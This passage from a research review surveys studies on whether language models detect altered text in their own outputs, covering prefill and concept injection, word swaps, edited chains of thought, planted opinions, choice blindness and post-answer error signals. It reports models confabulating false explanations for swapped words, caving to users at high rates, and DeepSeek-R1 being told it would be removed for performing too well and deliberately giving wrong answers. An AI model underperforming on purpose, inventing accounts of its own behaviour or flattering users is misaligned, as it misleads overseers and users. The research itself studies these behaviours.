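The effect was close to zero for chat models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats for those with about 70 billion. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B did not show it. Asvin G. and Lindsey report that the instruct version had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web text, but this larger gap reflects differences in subject and formatting as well as authorship.

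They traced the effect through the training of OLMo-3 32B, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage. The effect first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, but only for text in the assistant's turn. After preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the effect also appeared for text in the user's turn and text with no chat formatting.

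One possible cause is surprisal. A model's own text mostly consists of tokens it considered likely, and it may become more confident after a run of them. To test this, Asvin G. and Lindsey fixed a context, added one token that the model considered more or less likely, and measured the entropy of the next prediction. If H is the entropy before the token, S the token's surprisal, and H′ the entropy after it, the results approximately follow a straight line:

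(H′ − H)/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β

The fraction on the right is the excess surprisal divided by the entropy. In the capital-of-Australia example, it is about 6.2 if the sampler draws "Sydney" and about −0.8 if it draws "Canberra". Since a is positive, the equation predicts that the model will be less certain about what follows "Sydney".

The slope a was similar in all three settings tested: the instruct model at the start of a chat reply, the instruct model on web text, and the base model on web text. The constant β differed between chat and web text. On web text it was near zero, so entropy stayed roughly the same after a token exactly as surprising as expected. In the chat setting it was strongly negative, so entropy fell even after such a token. Low entropy in a chat reply therefore comes partly from the chat setting itself and is not a pure measure of whether the model recognizes its own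 text.

The link between surprisal and entropy is at least partly causal. Asvin G. and Lindsey found directions in the model's states that track the surprisal of the latest token. Pushing the states toward high surprisal raised the entropy of the output, and pushing them toward low surprisal reduced it. They also found directions that track entropy, but pushing along those made almost no difference.

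The model in effect compares each token with its plan, in the narrowest sense of the word, as it writes. An unplanned slip such as "Sydney" should therefore leave a trace in the states that follow it, while a planned error should not.

In the cache experiment, the model apparently didn't draw on this trace when asked to check its work. Asvin G. and Lindsey split the effect of swapping the stored request into a part along the surprisal and entropy directions and a part outside them. The first part alone didn't change the verdict, and the second alone reproduced the full effect. So a model could become less certain after a slip and still not report the slip when asked. However, the test covered only one model and prefills on an unplanned topic, and a verdict on a single wrong word might still use surprisal.

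### Simpler explanations

Most criticism of research on introspection in language models concerns a different task, in which the researcher injects a concept and asks whether the model detects an "injected thought". Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Several groups have since tested whether simpler processes could produce such results, and their explanations can also apply to the prefill experiment.

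*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B's apparent detection of injections was a general bias toward "yes". After correction for its usual preference for "no", the model seemed to detect strong injections in the first layer with 97.3% accuracy. But the same injections pushed it toward "yes" just as much on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The two shifts were almost identical across all settings.

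"Yes, I meant to say that" is also an affirmative answer, so a similar bias could reduce apologies in the prefill experiment. But then a random word's vector should reduce them about as much as the matching one, and it doesn't. Hahami and colleagues also found that a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, can use information about an injection when a bias toward "yes" doesn't help. When they injected a concept into one of ten sentences, the model picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance, though only for injections in early layers.

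In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) propose that models detect irregularity in general. They added a condition in which nothing was injected, but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often classified these trials as injections. Both models still failed to distinguish prompt manipulation from injection when they were given a third option for manipulation through the prompt.

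In the prefill results, the model seems to respond to a mismatch between the word and the states before it, rather than to irregularity in general. Adding the concept of bread to a sentence about a painting makes the model's states more unusual, so general sensitivity to irregularity should have produced more reports of an accident, but there were fewer.

For introspection in a strong sense, Singh and colleagues also require the model to represent facts about its own representations, such as "I was going to say bread". The prefill experiment doesn't establish that the model does this, and Lindsey says that none of the experiments demonstrates such representations directly. An attention head could compare two vectors without representing either as an intention. The comparison is useful for catching errors whether or not the model has such representations.

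### Information that a model has but doesn't report

Two studies from early 2026 suggest that models can have access to earlier states and still deny it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first turn of a conversation, whose text was fixed. They removed the vector before asking the model about it, so any trace had to come through the cache. When they asked a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

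The model could also pick out some of the injected concepts from a list of nine, which a general disturbance wouldn't explain. When the researchers converted the states of intermediate layers into word probabilities, the signal for "yes" was strongest a few layers before the end and then dropped sharply. The effect of the prompt varied between models. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their results may partly reflect the injected concept persisting in the cache rather than the model recognizing it as an injection.

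*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) offers a possible reason for the denials. It reports that Gemma 3 27B has features that produce "no" by default when someone asks about injected thoughts, and other features that respond to an injection and suppress that default. Removing a direction in the model's states that is associated with refusing requests raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. The base model could not distinguish injections from ordinary trials. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability to detect injections appeared with preference training, one stage later than the entropy effect in the closely related OLMo-3. This fits the idea that a model's explicit reports and its automatic response to its own text have separate origins.

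Nobody has shown that this circuit also produces verdicts on prefilled words, and the difference in layers that Lindsey found in Opus 4.1 suggests that it may not. But the general problem probably applies to those verdicts too. If a model's verdict is that its text is fine, the model may have no conflicting stored plan, or it may have one that the question didn't lead it to use.

### Mismatches that nobody planted

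In all of these experiments, someone tampered with the text or the states. "Answer thrashing" may be a natural case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on it, and the card for the later Claude Mythos Preview discusses it again. *Answer Thrashing*, a third party's page of notes on the Mythos Preview card, describes two examples. In one, the model kept writing "81.0 mW" although its reasoning pointed to 405 or 810, and it wrote that the number was wrong. In the other, it kept typing the wrong variable name in code. According to the notes, answer thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of transcripts, and the model usually recovers.

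These cases are not clearly slips or planned errors. If "81.0" had a probability of 0.02 each time, the chance of sampling it three times in a row would be 1 in 125,000. More likely, the model's next-token probabilities favored the wrong number even though its reasoning supported another. The number would then match the plan in the narrow sense but contradict it in the broader sense, and a check based on surprisal would miss the error.

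The model detected the error without being asked to check, but it may not have needed a stored plan to do so. If it had already written 405 or 810 in its reasoning, it could have detected the error by comparing both numbers in the text. To test this, someone would have to change the written reasoning or the states behind it, as in the experiments with planted words.

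## Whether a model notices that its text has been altered

Replacing a word while a model writes creates an artificial slip. A model that routinely compared its text with its plan should notice it, but models seldom mention such changes unless someone asks. When they detect one, they often rely on clues that any reader could see.

### Replacing a word during generation

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) had 19 open models, with roughly 2 to 72 billion parameters, answer 100 simple factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word such as "canoe", and the model continued from the altered text. The models received no warning of this. Cetoli tested each question with each of 100 random words and with the phrase "Mandela effect", for 10,100 trials per model.

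Three of the 19 models, each from a different family, judged all the replies by majority vote. Between 1% and 46% of each model's replies mentioned that a word was out of place. Fewer than 0.1% of all replies mentioned that a word had been replaced, and no model exceeded 1.3%. Most replies (62% to 97%) derailed, meaning they became incoherent, repeated themselves or kept returning to the odd word, though 12% to 48% still gave the right answer. The phrase "Mandela effect", a name for false memories that many people share, might have served as a hint. It raised the share of replies that mentioned an out-of-place word from 16% to 22%, and the share that derailed from 78% to 89%.

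When a reply did explain the odd word, the explanation was usually false. Qwen2.5-72B correctly gave the number of days in a week and then began another sentence with "The", which the software changed to "Rowboat". The model continued, "I meant to say 'That's all!' instead of 'Rowboat.' My mistake!" Gemma 3 27B wrote that it had been trying to be playful, and Qwen2.5-14B attributed the word to a typo in the user's question.

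The test makes it hard to name the substitution because the software also replaced "the" in the model's comments, so no model could write that "canoe" stood where "the" should be. One reply the judges credited contains the sentence "Lantern is replaced with lantern". The flagging rate is less affected by this problem, but it doesn't count silent repairs, and a model might not mention a change it noticed because the user had only asked for a fact.

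Cetoli also measured the average surprisal of the eight tokens after each replacement and compared it with the average for an unaltered answer to the same question. Surprisal rose in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats. Because the models used greedy decoding, each token was the model's top choice, so higher surprisal means the model was less confident in those choices. A rise of 0.54 nats means the top choices had about 58% of their usual probability, on a geometric average.

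| Model | Replies that flagged an odd word | Rise in surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46% | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 0.38 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13% | 0.54 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3% | 0.40 |
| Phi-4 | 1% | 0.30 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 1% | 0.06 |

Models whose predictions changed more did not flag more often. Across all 19 models, the correlation between prediction change and flagging rate is about −0.2, though larger disturbances might still lead to more flagging within a single model. Model family mattered more. The five models with the highest flagging rates are all Qwen2.5 models or DeepSeek reasoning models built on them, while the newer Qwen3.6 27B flagged only 5% of replies.

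Cetoli concludes that every model registers the swap internally. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the models compared the word with a plan. A model would probably also become less certain after reading "canoe" in someone else's sentence. The word after "the" is also often harder to predict than an average token, so a small part of the rise in uncertainty might occur even if no word were replaced. The flagged replies are just as ambiguous, since "canoe" looks absurd to any reader. Putting the same altered answers in a user's message would help separate the two explanations.

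### Editing a chain of thought

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives researchers more text to change. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four open models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking. They altered half of the models' chains of thought on difficult science, general-knowledge and mathematics questions, then asked the models whether each chain had been modified. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

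Without a warning about possible edits, the models did no better than chance at detecting them. With a warning, they did modestly better, though the improvement was often not statistically significant. On two of the three sets of questions, most results were at chance even when the researchers had deleted the entire second half of the reasoning. Results were similar when they replaced all of the reasoning with another model's. Models that had to point out changes while they were still reasoning generally did no better, and sometimes did worse.

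Napa and colleagues then gave each model chains that another model had written. If a model detected edits by comparing the text with its own plan, it should detect them better in its own chains. On the general-knowledge questions, no model showed a significant difference, and GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on other models' chains. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models have only a general ability to spot abnormal reasoning.

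This is evidence against a strong comparison with the plan, but it doesn't rule out a weak one. Accuracy was low in both conditions, so there was little room for a difference between them. The chains of thought also came after a message about tampering, and a model that first reasoned without that message could no longer consult its original plan.

The type of edit made a much larger difference. In another test, the researchers told the models that one step had changed, and how, and asked them to find it. The models found an added sentence about the Amazon rainforest in 42.5% (GPT-OSS-120B) to 89.5% (Qwen) of cases on the general-knowledge questions. Their accuracy was in the low single digits when a step had been deleted or paraphrased.

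In a yes-or-no test, Napa and colleagues replaced the rainforest sentence with an on-topic statement that didn't follow from the reasoning. Accuracy fell below 50% for every model. A model that always answered "no" would score 50%, so something besides failing to notice the change must have lowered the scores, perhaps missing or misformatted verdicts.

Both inserted sentences depart from what the model would have written, but only the one about the rainforest is obviously out of place. The results are therefore better explained by the model reading its text than by it comparing the text with a plan. The examples of successful detection also fit this explanation, because they relied on cues that any careful reader could have noticed. Kimi K2.5 found a deleted step because the reasoning covered options A to G and then skipped to I, and it found a paraphrased step because the wording broke a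 pattern that all the other steps followed.

Informal experiments in 2025 with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B gave similar results. When researchers replaced a sentence in the model's reasoning with "I'm a pirate!", R1 reported tampering 42.2% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 1.4%. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, both models identified it at about the rate expected by chance.

R1 was more likely to detect inserted text when the text conflicted with its instructions. The researchers told R1 to act as a harmful medical assistant and to call out any thoughts that were not its own, then inserted a reminder to give safe advice. R1 called the reminder foreign in 38% of cases, with a false alarm rate of 2%.

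False alarms were much more common in another setting, where the researchers told R1 that they would remove it if it performed too well but did not alter its reasoning. R1 reported tampering in 20% of cases, against 0.1% without the threat. Often it had become confused about which wrong answer to give and mistook its confusion for a sign of tampering.

### Planting an opinion

Wang and colleagues wanted to plant text that safety training wouldn't lead a model to reject, so they asked eight models about trivial preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then planted text that argued for one of the options, in the form of unfinished reasoning, the opening of an answer or a complete earlier reply. Afterward they asked the model whether anyone had inserted text into its turns, and required an immediate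 answer.

When the planted text went against its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected it in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the type of text. It never disowned text it had written. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also did better than chance. The other four models, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 3 27B, almost never reported an insertion.

Opus 4.5's accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers asked. It did worse when they asked only whether it had written every word, without mentioning tampering. It did much better when they let it reason first or explained how prefills work and what to look for. For planted earlier replies, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on altered and unaltered text) rose from near the 50% expected by chance to about 70%. With the most effective method, it detected about 95% of planted reasoning.

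A warning at the start of the conversation raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points. But it also made Opus 4.5 move away from its stated preference more often when its earlier reply had not been altered, in 12% of trials, up from 1%.

Wang and colleagues separately recorded whether a model reverted to its usual preference. Across models and types of text, whether a model flagged the planted text was almost unrelated to whether it reverted (r = 0.08). When they planted the opening of an answer, Opus 4.5 flagged the text but kept the planted opinion in 28% of trials, and dropped the opinion without flagging the text in 12%. When they planted an earlier reply, it flagged the text but kept the opinion in 4% of trials, and dropped the opinion without flagging the text in 28%.

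A model can revert to its usual answer without access to a plan, because when the user asks for a final answer after the planted reply, it can work out its preference again, and the same weights lead to the same option. In 53% of the cases where Opus 4.5 reverted in this setting, it gave its usual answer without acknowledging the planted one. For example, after a planted recommendation of pop as background music, it recommended lo-fi. Recomputing the preference explains this behavior as well as remembering an original intention does.

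### What gives planted text away

In the basic version of the experiment, the tested model had written the planted text itself when told to argue for a given option. Wang and colleagues then had other models reword the text without changing its argument. The table shows how the odds of flagging and of reverting change when the text is in another model's style, and when it goes against the tested model's preference. A value of 1 means no effect.

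| Model | Flagging: other style | Flagging: against preference | Reverting: other style | Reverting: against preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 13.5 |

The Claude models mainly detected unfamiliar style, while Gemini 3 Flash responded to the opinion and not to the style. (The effect of preference on flagging in Haiku 4.5 is not statistically significant, and the effect of style on reverting in Opus 4.5 nearly disappears in an analysis that allows for differences between questions.)

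Sensitivity to style could involve the plan, because text in a foreign style consists of words that the model gave a lower probability. But a model that had learned what its own writing looks like would also notice the change, so this experiment can't show whether the plan is involved.

Wang and colleagues couldn't insert text into the hidden reasoning of closed models, so they put an opening reasoning tag in the visible reply. Opus 4.5 rarely writes such a tag when it answers a casual question. When it detected planted reasoning, its explanation mentioned an unusual structure 97% of the time. The 95% detection rate is therefore probably due in large part to the tag, and is weak evidence that the model compared the reasoning with what it had intended.

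When Opus 4.5 detected the other kinds of planted text, its explanation usually mentioned that the voice was wrong (77% of detected openings and 69% of detected earlier replies). A model can invent its explanation, but the rewording experiment independently confirms that style matters.

Formatting also caused problems by accident, because the evaluation software had added hidden tags to some of GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags when it judged who had written the messages, and its judgments changed substantially once the researchers removed the tags.

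Models may judge whether they wrote a transcript partly by what the assistant does in it. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of transcripts in which the assistant had taken seriously harmful actions. There were no comparable transcripts of its own to test how often it would wrongly disown them, so it may disown bad behavior regardless of who wrote the transcript. On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim transcripts in which the assistant had solved the problem. Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything on these tasks, including most of its own successful work.

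To remove many of these differences, Wang and colleagues showed 14 models the same conversations from two public datasets, with one assistant turn either left alone or replaced. Opus 4.6 did best, with a score of 0.80, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen replaced turn as more suspicious than a randomly chosen original one 80% of the time, against 50% by chance. But the tested models hadn't written the original turns either, so the task was to find text that didn't fit the conversation. When the researchers only asked for a continuation, the models almost never commented on the replaced turn, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

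A model may fail to notice that its text has been altered partly because it takes the label on a message as evidence of who wrote it. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) compares the same text in an assistant, a user and a system message, so that only the header naming the role differs. It argues that the assistant header alone gives the text an internal mark as the model's own. If a model relies on this mark, it will treat whatever appears in its turn as its own writing unless something else looks wrong.

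### Telling a model that it chose the other option

People show a related failure called choice blindness. After someone chooses one of two options, an experimenter secretly presents the other as their choice, and the person often defends it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI-written replies, then showed them the rejected reply as their choice. The participants missed 91% of 200 swaps.

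Wu adapted the test for 15 language models, using 200 pairs of replies. Each model chose one reply from each pair and explained why. The user then calmly said that the model had preferred the other one and asked it to elaborate. The transcript was unchanged, so the model could check its original answer, whereas the human participants could no longer see the two replies side by side.

Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33%. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 called reply A unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as focused and clear. Models were more likely to accept the statement when their original preference was weak.

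In a second version, the models gave only the letter of their choice, with no explanation. Acceptance of the false statement rose significantly in four of the 15 models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. One model showed the opposite effect, and six rejected the statement almost every time in both versions. Wu infers that some models detect the swap by comparing the user's statement with their written reasons and have no real self-monitoring.

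Other explanations are possible. The letter was still in the transcript, so a model that accepted the false statement could have compared it with the letter, and either didn't or gave the letter little weight. Wu had also removed the hidden reasoning in which R1 made its choice, so by the second turn R1 had only the letter to go on. The removed reasoning can't explain all four increases, because Wu lists only two models whose reasoning was removed.

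A model could also notice the error and go along with it. In a separate condition, the user described the model's choice correctly but said that the other reply was much better. The 13 models gave in at a median rate of 91.4%. Models that give in this easily may also accept a false account of their choice out of politeness. The rate at which they accepted the false account is therefore an upper limit on how often they failed to notice the error.

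### A signal that models seldom report

These results are compatible with the experiments in which changing a model's earlier states changed its verdict on a planted word, because the tasks were different. Lindsey asked directly whether the word was an accident, and Llama-3.1-70B apparently compared its answer with the stored request only when it had to give a verdict. Cetoli's models only had to continue the text, and a reply about the days of the week doesn't normally include remarks on its own wording.

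The large effect of elicitation on Opus 4.5 fits this account, although much of the improvement may come from closer reading. The account doesn't fully explain the weak results on edited reasoning, since the researchers did ask about edits there. One possible reason is that Lindsey asked about one word immediately after it appeared, while Napa and colleagues asked about a long chain in which the edit could be anywhere. Their edits may also have been hard to detect by comparison, because a deletion leaves no wrong word behind. Although a paraphrase departs from the most likely wording at several points, ordinary sampling does too.

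Even when a signal is available, a model's verbal answer may not reflect it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes an experiment in which models judged sentences, for instance on whether they were grammatical. A model's judgments tracked its own probabilities for the sentences no better than they tracked other models' probabilities. The overview also reports that a model trained to predict its own behavior did so better than a second model trained on the same behavior, and it therefore calls the evidence that models have privileged access to their internal states mixed.

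All of these detection rates come from models that developers have since surpassed, the newest closed one being Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section on self-recognition bias but none on whether the model notices edits to its output. The company's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports minor regressions in susceptibility to prefills, which concerns whether a model goes along with planted text rather than whether it detects it.

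Newer models may well do better. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did better than most of the other models that Wang and colleagues tested. Napa and colleagues suspect that the leading closed models would detect edited reasoning most accurately, but outside researchers can't check this because the developers don't let users insert text into the chain of thought.

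## The evaluation a model makes after finishing an answer

Outside experiments, a model usually reviews its own unaltered answer. Under greedy decoding, every mistake in such an answer is a planned error, so comparing the answer with the plan can't catch it. Yet models still reject some of these answers. Researchers at Google DeepMind have traced this partly to a *post-answer signal*, an internal evaluation at the token just after the answer ends.

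### First-order and second-order confidence

Neuroscientists who study decisions distinguish two accounts of confidence. In *first-order* confidence, the signal that produces a choice also determines how confident the chooser is in it. For a language model, this signal is the probability of the answer's tokens. In *second-order* confidence, a partly separate process evaluates the finished choice and can reach a different result.

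Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.45 as the capital of Australia and "Canberra" 0.40. Greedy decoding writes "Sydney". A purely first-order system checking that answer has only the same probabilities to use, and "Sydney" still has the highest. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, conclude that such a system can't detect its errors. This is slightly too strong, because a probability of 0.45 is a reason for doubt. The system could express low confidence or decline to answer, but it would have no reason to prefer another answer.

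A second-order evaluation could provide those grounds. Kumaran and colleagues compare answering and evaluating to recall and recognition in human memory. People who can't recall a name may still recognize that a suggested name is wrong. Similarly, the model has only the question to work from when it retrieves a fact for its answer, but when it evaluates the answer, it can look at the question and answer together and judge whether they fit.

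### Asking a model to verify and then correct

Kumaran and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. The model first gave a short answer by greedy decoding, without reasoning, and rated its confidence. In a new prompt, the researchers showed it the question and "Your answer:" followed by what it had written, and asked whether this was correct, yes or no. Finally, they asked what it believed the correct answer was.

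Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. The usual measure of how well a judge separates two such groups is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of right answers endorsed) − z(share of wrong answers endorsed)

Here z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, and a d′ of 0 means that the judge can't tell the groups apart. Gemma's d′ was 1.67. Roughly five in six of the answers it rejected were wrong. Its approval was much less informative, since about 81% of the answers it endorsed were right, compared with 75.5% of all its answers.

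Gemma rejected nearly a third of its wrong answers. Because decoding was greedy, these were all planned errors. Verification used a new prompt, so Gemma caught them without its original states, although it could form a similar prediction when it reread the question.

Accuracy rose from 75.5% for the first answers to 79.2% for the second, but the check accounts for only part of the gain. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, but also 27% of the wrong answers it had just endorsed. The endorsed answers made up more than a third of the 856 wrong answers it changed, and in both groups about one in three changed answers became correct. The researchers also forbade reasoning in the first answers but not in the second, which often contained some. Measuring the effect of the check would require comparing these results with second attempts made in the same free form, but without the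 first answer or the verdict.

The smaller Qwen 2.5 7B endorsed 95% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 58.5% to 63.2%.

### What predicts the verdict

Kumaran and colleagues compared three predictors of what Gemma would do: the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, its stated confidence, and a probe of its state at the line break after the answer. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

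| Predictor | Verdict, all answers | Verdict, wrong answers only | Whether a changed wrong answer becomes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Post-answer signal | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.61 |

Log-probability predicted reasonably well whether the first answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.76, slightly better than stated confidence at 0.74. But among wrong answers, it hardly predicted which ones Gemma would reject. This is the main behavioral evidence that Gemma's verdict on an answer doesn't just reflect how probable the answer was when Gemma generated it.

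The line break comes before the instruction to verify, so the model's state there can't depend on that instruction. Even so, the probe's score correlated at 0.91 with how strongly Gemma later preferred "yes" over "no", but only at 0.46 with whether the answer was right. The post-answer signal is therefore best understood as an early form of the verdict, including its mistakes.

Kumaran and colleagues also argue that the signal shows whether the model has the knowledge to fix an error. The AUROC of 0.61 for Gemma's own trivia answers supports this only weakly. The AUROC was 0.86 in part of a test on whether one sentence follows from another, but that test has only three possible labels, so a model that rejects one has only two left to choose from.

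### Where the evaluation forms

To find out whether the signal affects the verdict, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, which removed Gemma's information about what it had written. On this set of 1,000 questions, d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original state at a single position in a single layer. Doing this at the line break, about halfway through the network, raised d′ to 0.89, recovering 74% of the loss. Restoring the state at the next token had no effect, even though a probe could also predict the verdict from that token.

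The state at the line break is sufficient for most of the verdict but not necessary for it. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced that state with an average, d′ stayed about the same, apparently because the last token of the answer holds much of the same information. At the layer where the difference was clearest, d′ fell to 0.31 when they averaged both positions, compared with 0.82 when they averaged only the last answer token.

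The restored state might have worked simply by carrying the answer, which the model then evaluated when it had to reply. An experiment from the earlier work on stated confidence makes this less likely. When Kumaran and colleagues took the state at the line break from a question Gemma was unsure about and inserted it into one it was confident about, Gemma's stated confidence fell. The opposite swap raised it. If the state mainly carried the answer, a swap between two confident cases should also have lowered confidence, because it would have paired a question with the answer to a different one, but that swap had much less effect.

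Another experiment blocked attention between chosen positions, using a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9. When the final token of the prompt could not attend to the question or the answer, the rating changed in about 10% of trials, no more than in a control. When that token could not attend to the line break, the rating changed in about 21%. Preventing the line break from attending to the answer had a similar effect, but several layers earlier. The evaluation therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break, and from there to the rating.

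With a longer prompt, blocking the line break made no difference, probably because the tokens in between already contained the evaluation. This fits Li's finding that models store conclusions on punctuation and line breaks. Gemma can therefore rate an answer without using the answer's words again. The pattern around the line break also appeared in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, although the tokens of its written reasoning carried some of the same information.

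### Does the evaluation use the plan?

The model's state at the last token before an answer holds its plan for that answer, in the narrowest sense of "plan". Kumaran and colleagues steered this state, restored it after corrupting the answer, and replaced it with an average. None of these interventions changed Gemma's stated confidence, but the same interventions did change it when applied at the line break after the answer.

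In Lindsey's experiment, by contrast, changing the states before a planted word did affect whether Claude said it had meant to write the word. The two results are compatible because a model may use its plan to answer "Did you mean to say that?", which is about the plan, but not "How likely is your answer to be correct?", which is about the world. Kumaran and colleagues also changed only one position at a time, in one model. If the model forms its prediction again at later tokens, these tests would not detect it.

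Alternatively, the model may judge only the question and report low confidence whenever the question is hard. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could solve particular problems. On factual questions, the models mostly agreed on which were hard. After adjusting for overall accuracy, differences in confidence between models barely helped predict which would do better. But these judgments were about the models' abilities, whereas the post-answer signal is about a particular answer.

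Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate Gemma's verdict on its answer from how reliably Gemma answered each question, which they estimated from 20 sampled replies. They trained a probe to predict this reliability and found that the probe's direction in the model's internal space was almost at right angles to the direction for the verdict. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most pairs of directions in a space with 5,376 dimensions are nearly at right angles.

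A better argument comes from giving Gemma different wrong answers to the same 1,929 questions. GPT-4o wrote three for each question: one plausible, one on topic but clearly wrong, and one unrelated. Gemma endorsed 31% of the plausible answers, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of the unrelated ones. Because the questions were the same, the difference must come from the answers.

Gemma endorsed 59% of its own wrong answers to these questions, but the comparison doesn't establish favoritism because it doesn't isolate authorship. The prompt called the other answers "The candidate's answer", and they were probably less plausible to Gemma, whose own error is by definition the answer it ranked highest. Gemma's own errors also come only from questions it got wrong, whereas it had answered most of the 1,929 questions correctly. A test of authorship would have to keep the wrong answer the same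 and change only whose it appears to be.

### What small circuits compare

None of this shows what the model compares when it evaluates an answer, but researchers have worked that out in more detail for simple arithmetic in small models.

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on CountDown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model tried one combination after another and wrote "(not 28)" or "(this works)" after each. When an attempt succeeded, 33 of the model's 576 attention heads directed at least a tenth of their attention to the target number in the prompt. Disabling as few as three of these heads stopped the model from recognizing a correct solution.

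These heads are mostly in the first half of the network. They activate components in later layers that promote words such as "success" and "correct". When Lee and colleagues switched off only the later components, the model became less certain but still gave the right verdict. They found similar components in the model before this training and in a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. The model is reading when it makes this check, because it compares a number it has written with a number in the prompt. Lee and colleagues point out that most reasoning tasks don't supply the solution in the prompt.

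In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, worked solutions to simple addition problems and asked whether each was valid. A solution might read "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The models relied heavily on *consistency heads*, the paper's term for attention heads that respond when the digits in the equation match those in the conclusion.

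This method fails when the same mistake appears twice, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged both solutions correctly in only 12% of pairs containing one such solution and one correct one. The model detected far more of these errors when the researchers replaced the output of six consistency heads with the output those heads produced on a solution where the two numbers didn't match.

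All four models could calculate the sums with 100% accuracy, but the correct sum appears only in the higher layers, too late for the check by the consistency heads in the lower and middle layers. Bertolazzi and colleagues copied the state from layer 22, where the sum was available, into layer 1 at the next digit. This improved Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy on repeated errors by around 81%.

Writing out the calculation should have a similar effect, because a written token enters the network at the first layer, so every later layer can use it. This may be partly why a written recalculation catches errors that a one-word verdict misses. Nobody has shown that larger models check arithmetic in the same way. Consistency heads also can't explain how Gemma rejects a wrong trivia answer, since the prompt contains no second copy of the answer to compare it with.

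### Errors in longer reasoning

The post-answer signal suggests that models might also detect mistakes during longer reasoning. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes on models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The probes distinguished correct from incorrect reasoning with an AUROC of 0.95. The models' stated confidence hardly differed between the two, at 4.87 out of 5 for correct reasoning and 4.55 for incorrect.

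Yuan and colleagues then tried and failed to fix the errors with the signal in four ways, including steering and patching. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic, not causal. This is consistent with the patching results on Gemma, because changing the verdict on a finished answer is much easier than correcting a chain of reasoning. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.79 at the first reasoning step, so part of what they detect may be the difficulty of the problem.

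*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence in each step does not reflect errors as they occur. But when the researchers inserted words expressing uncertainty at the point of failure, the models went on to make repairs. An internal signal of error may therefore be of little use until it appears in the text.

### P(True), and which errors it catches

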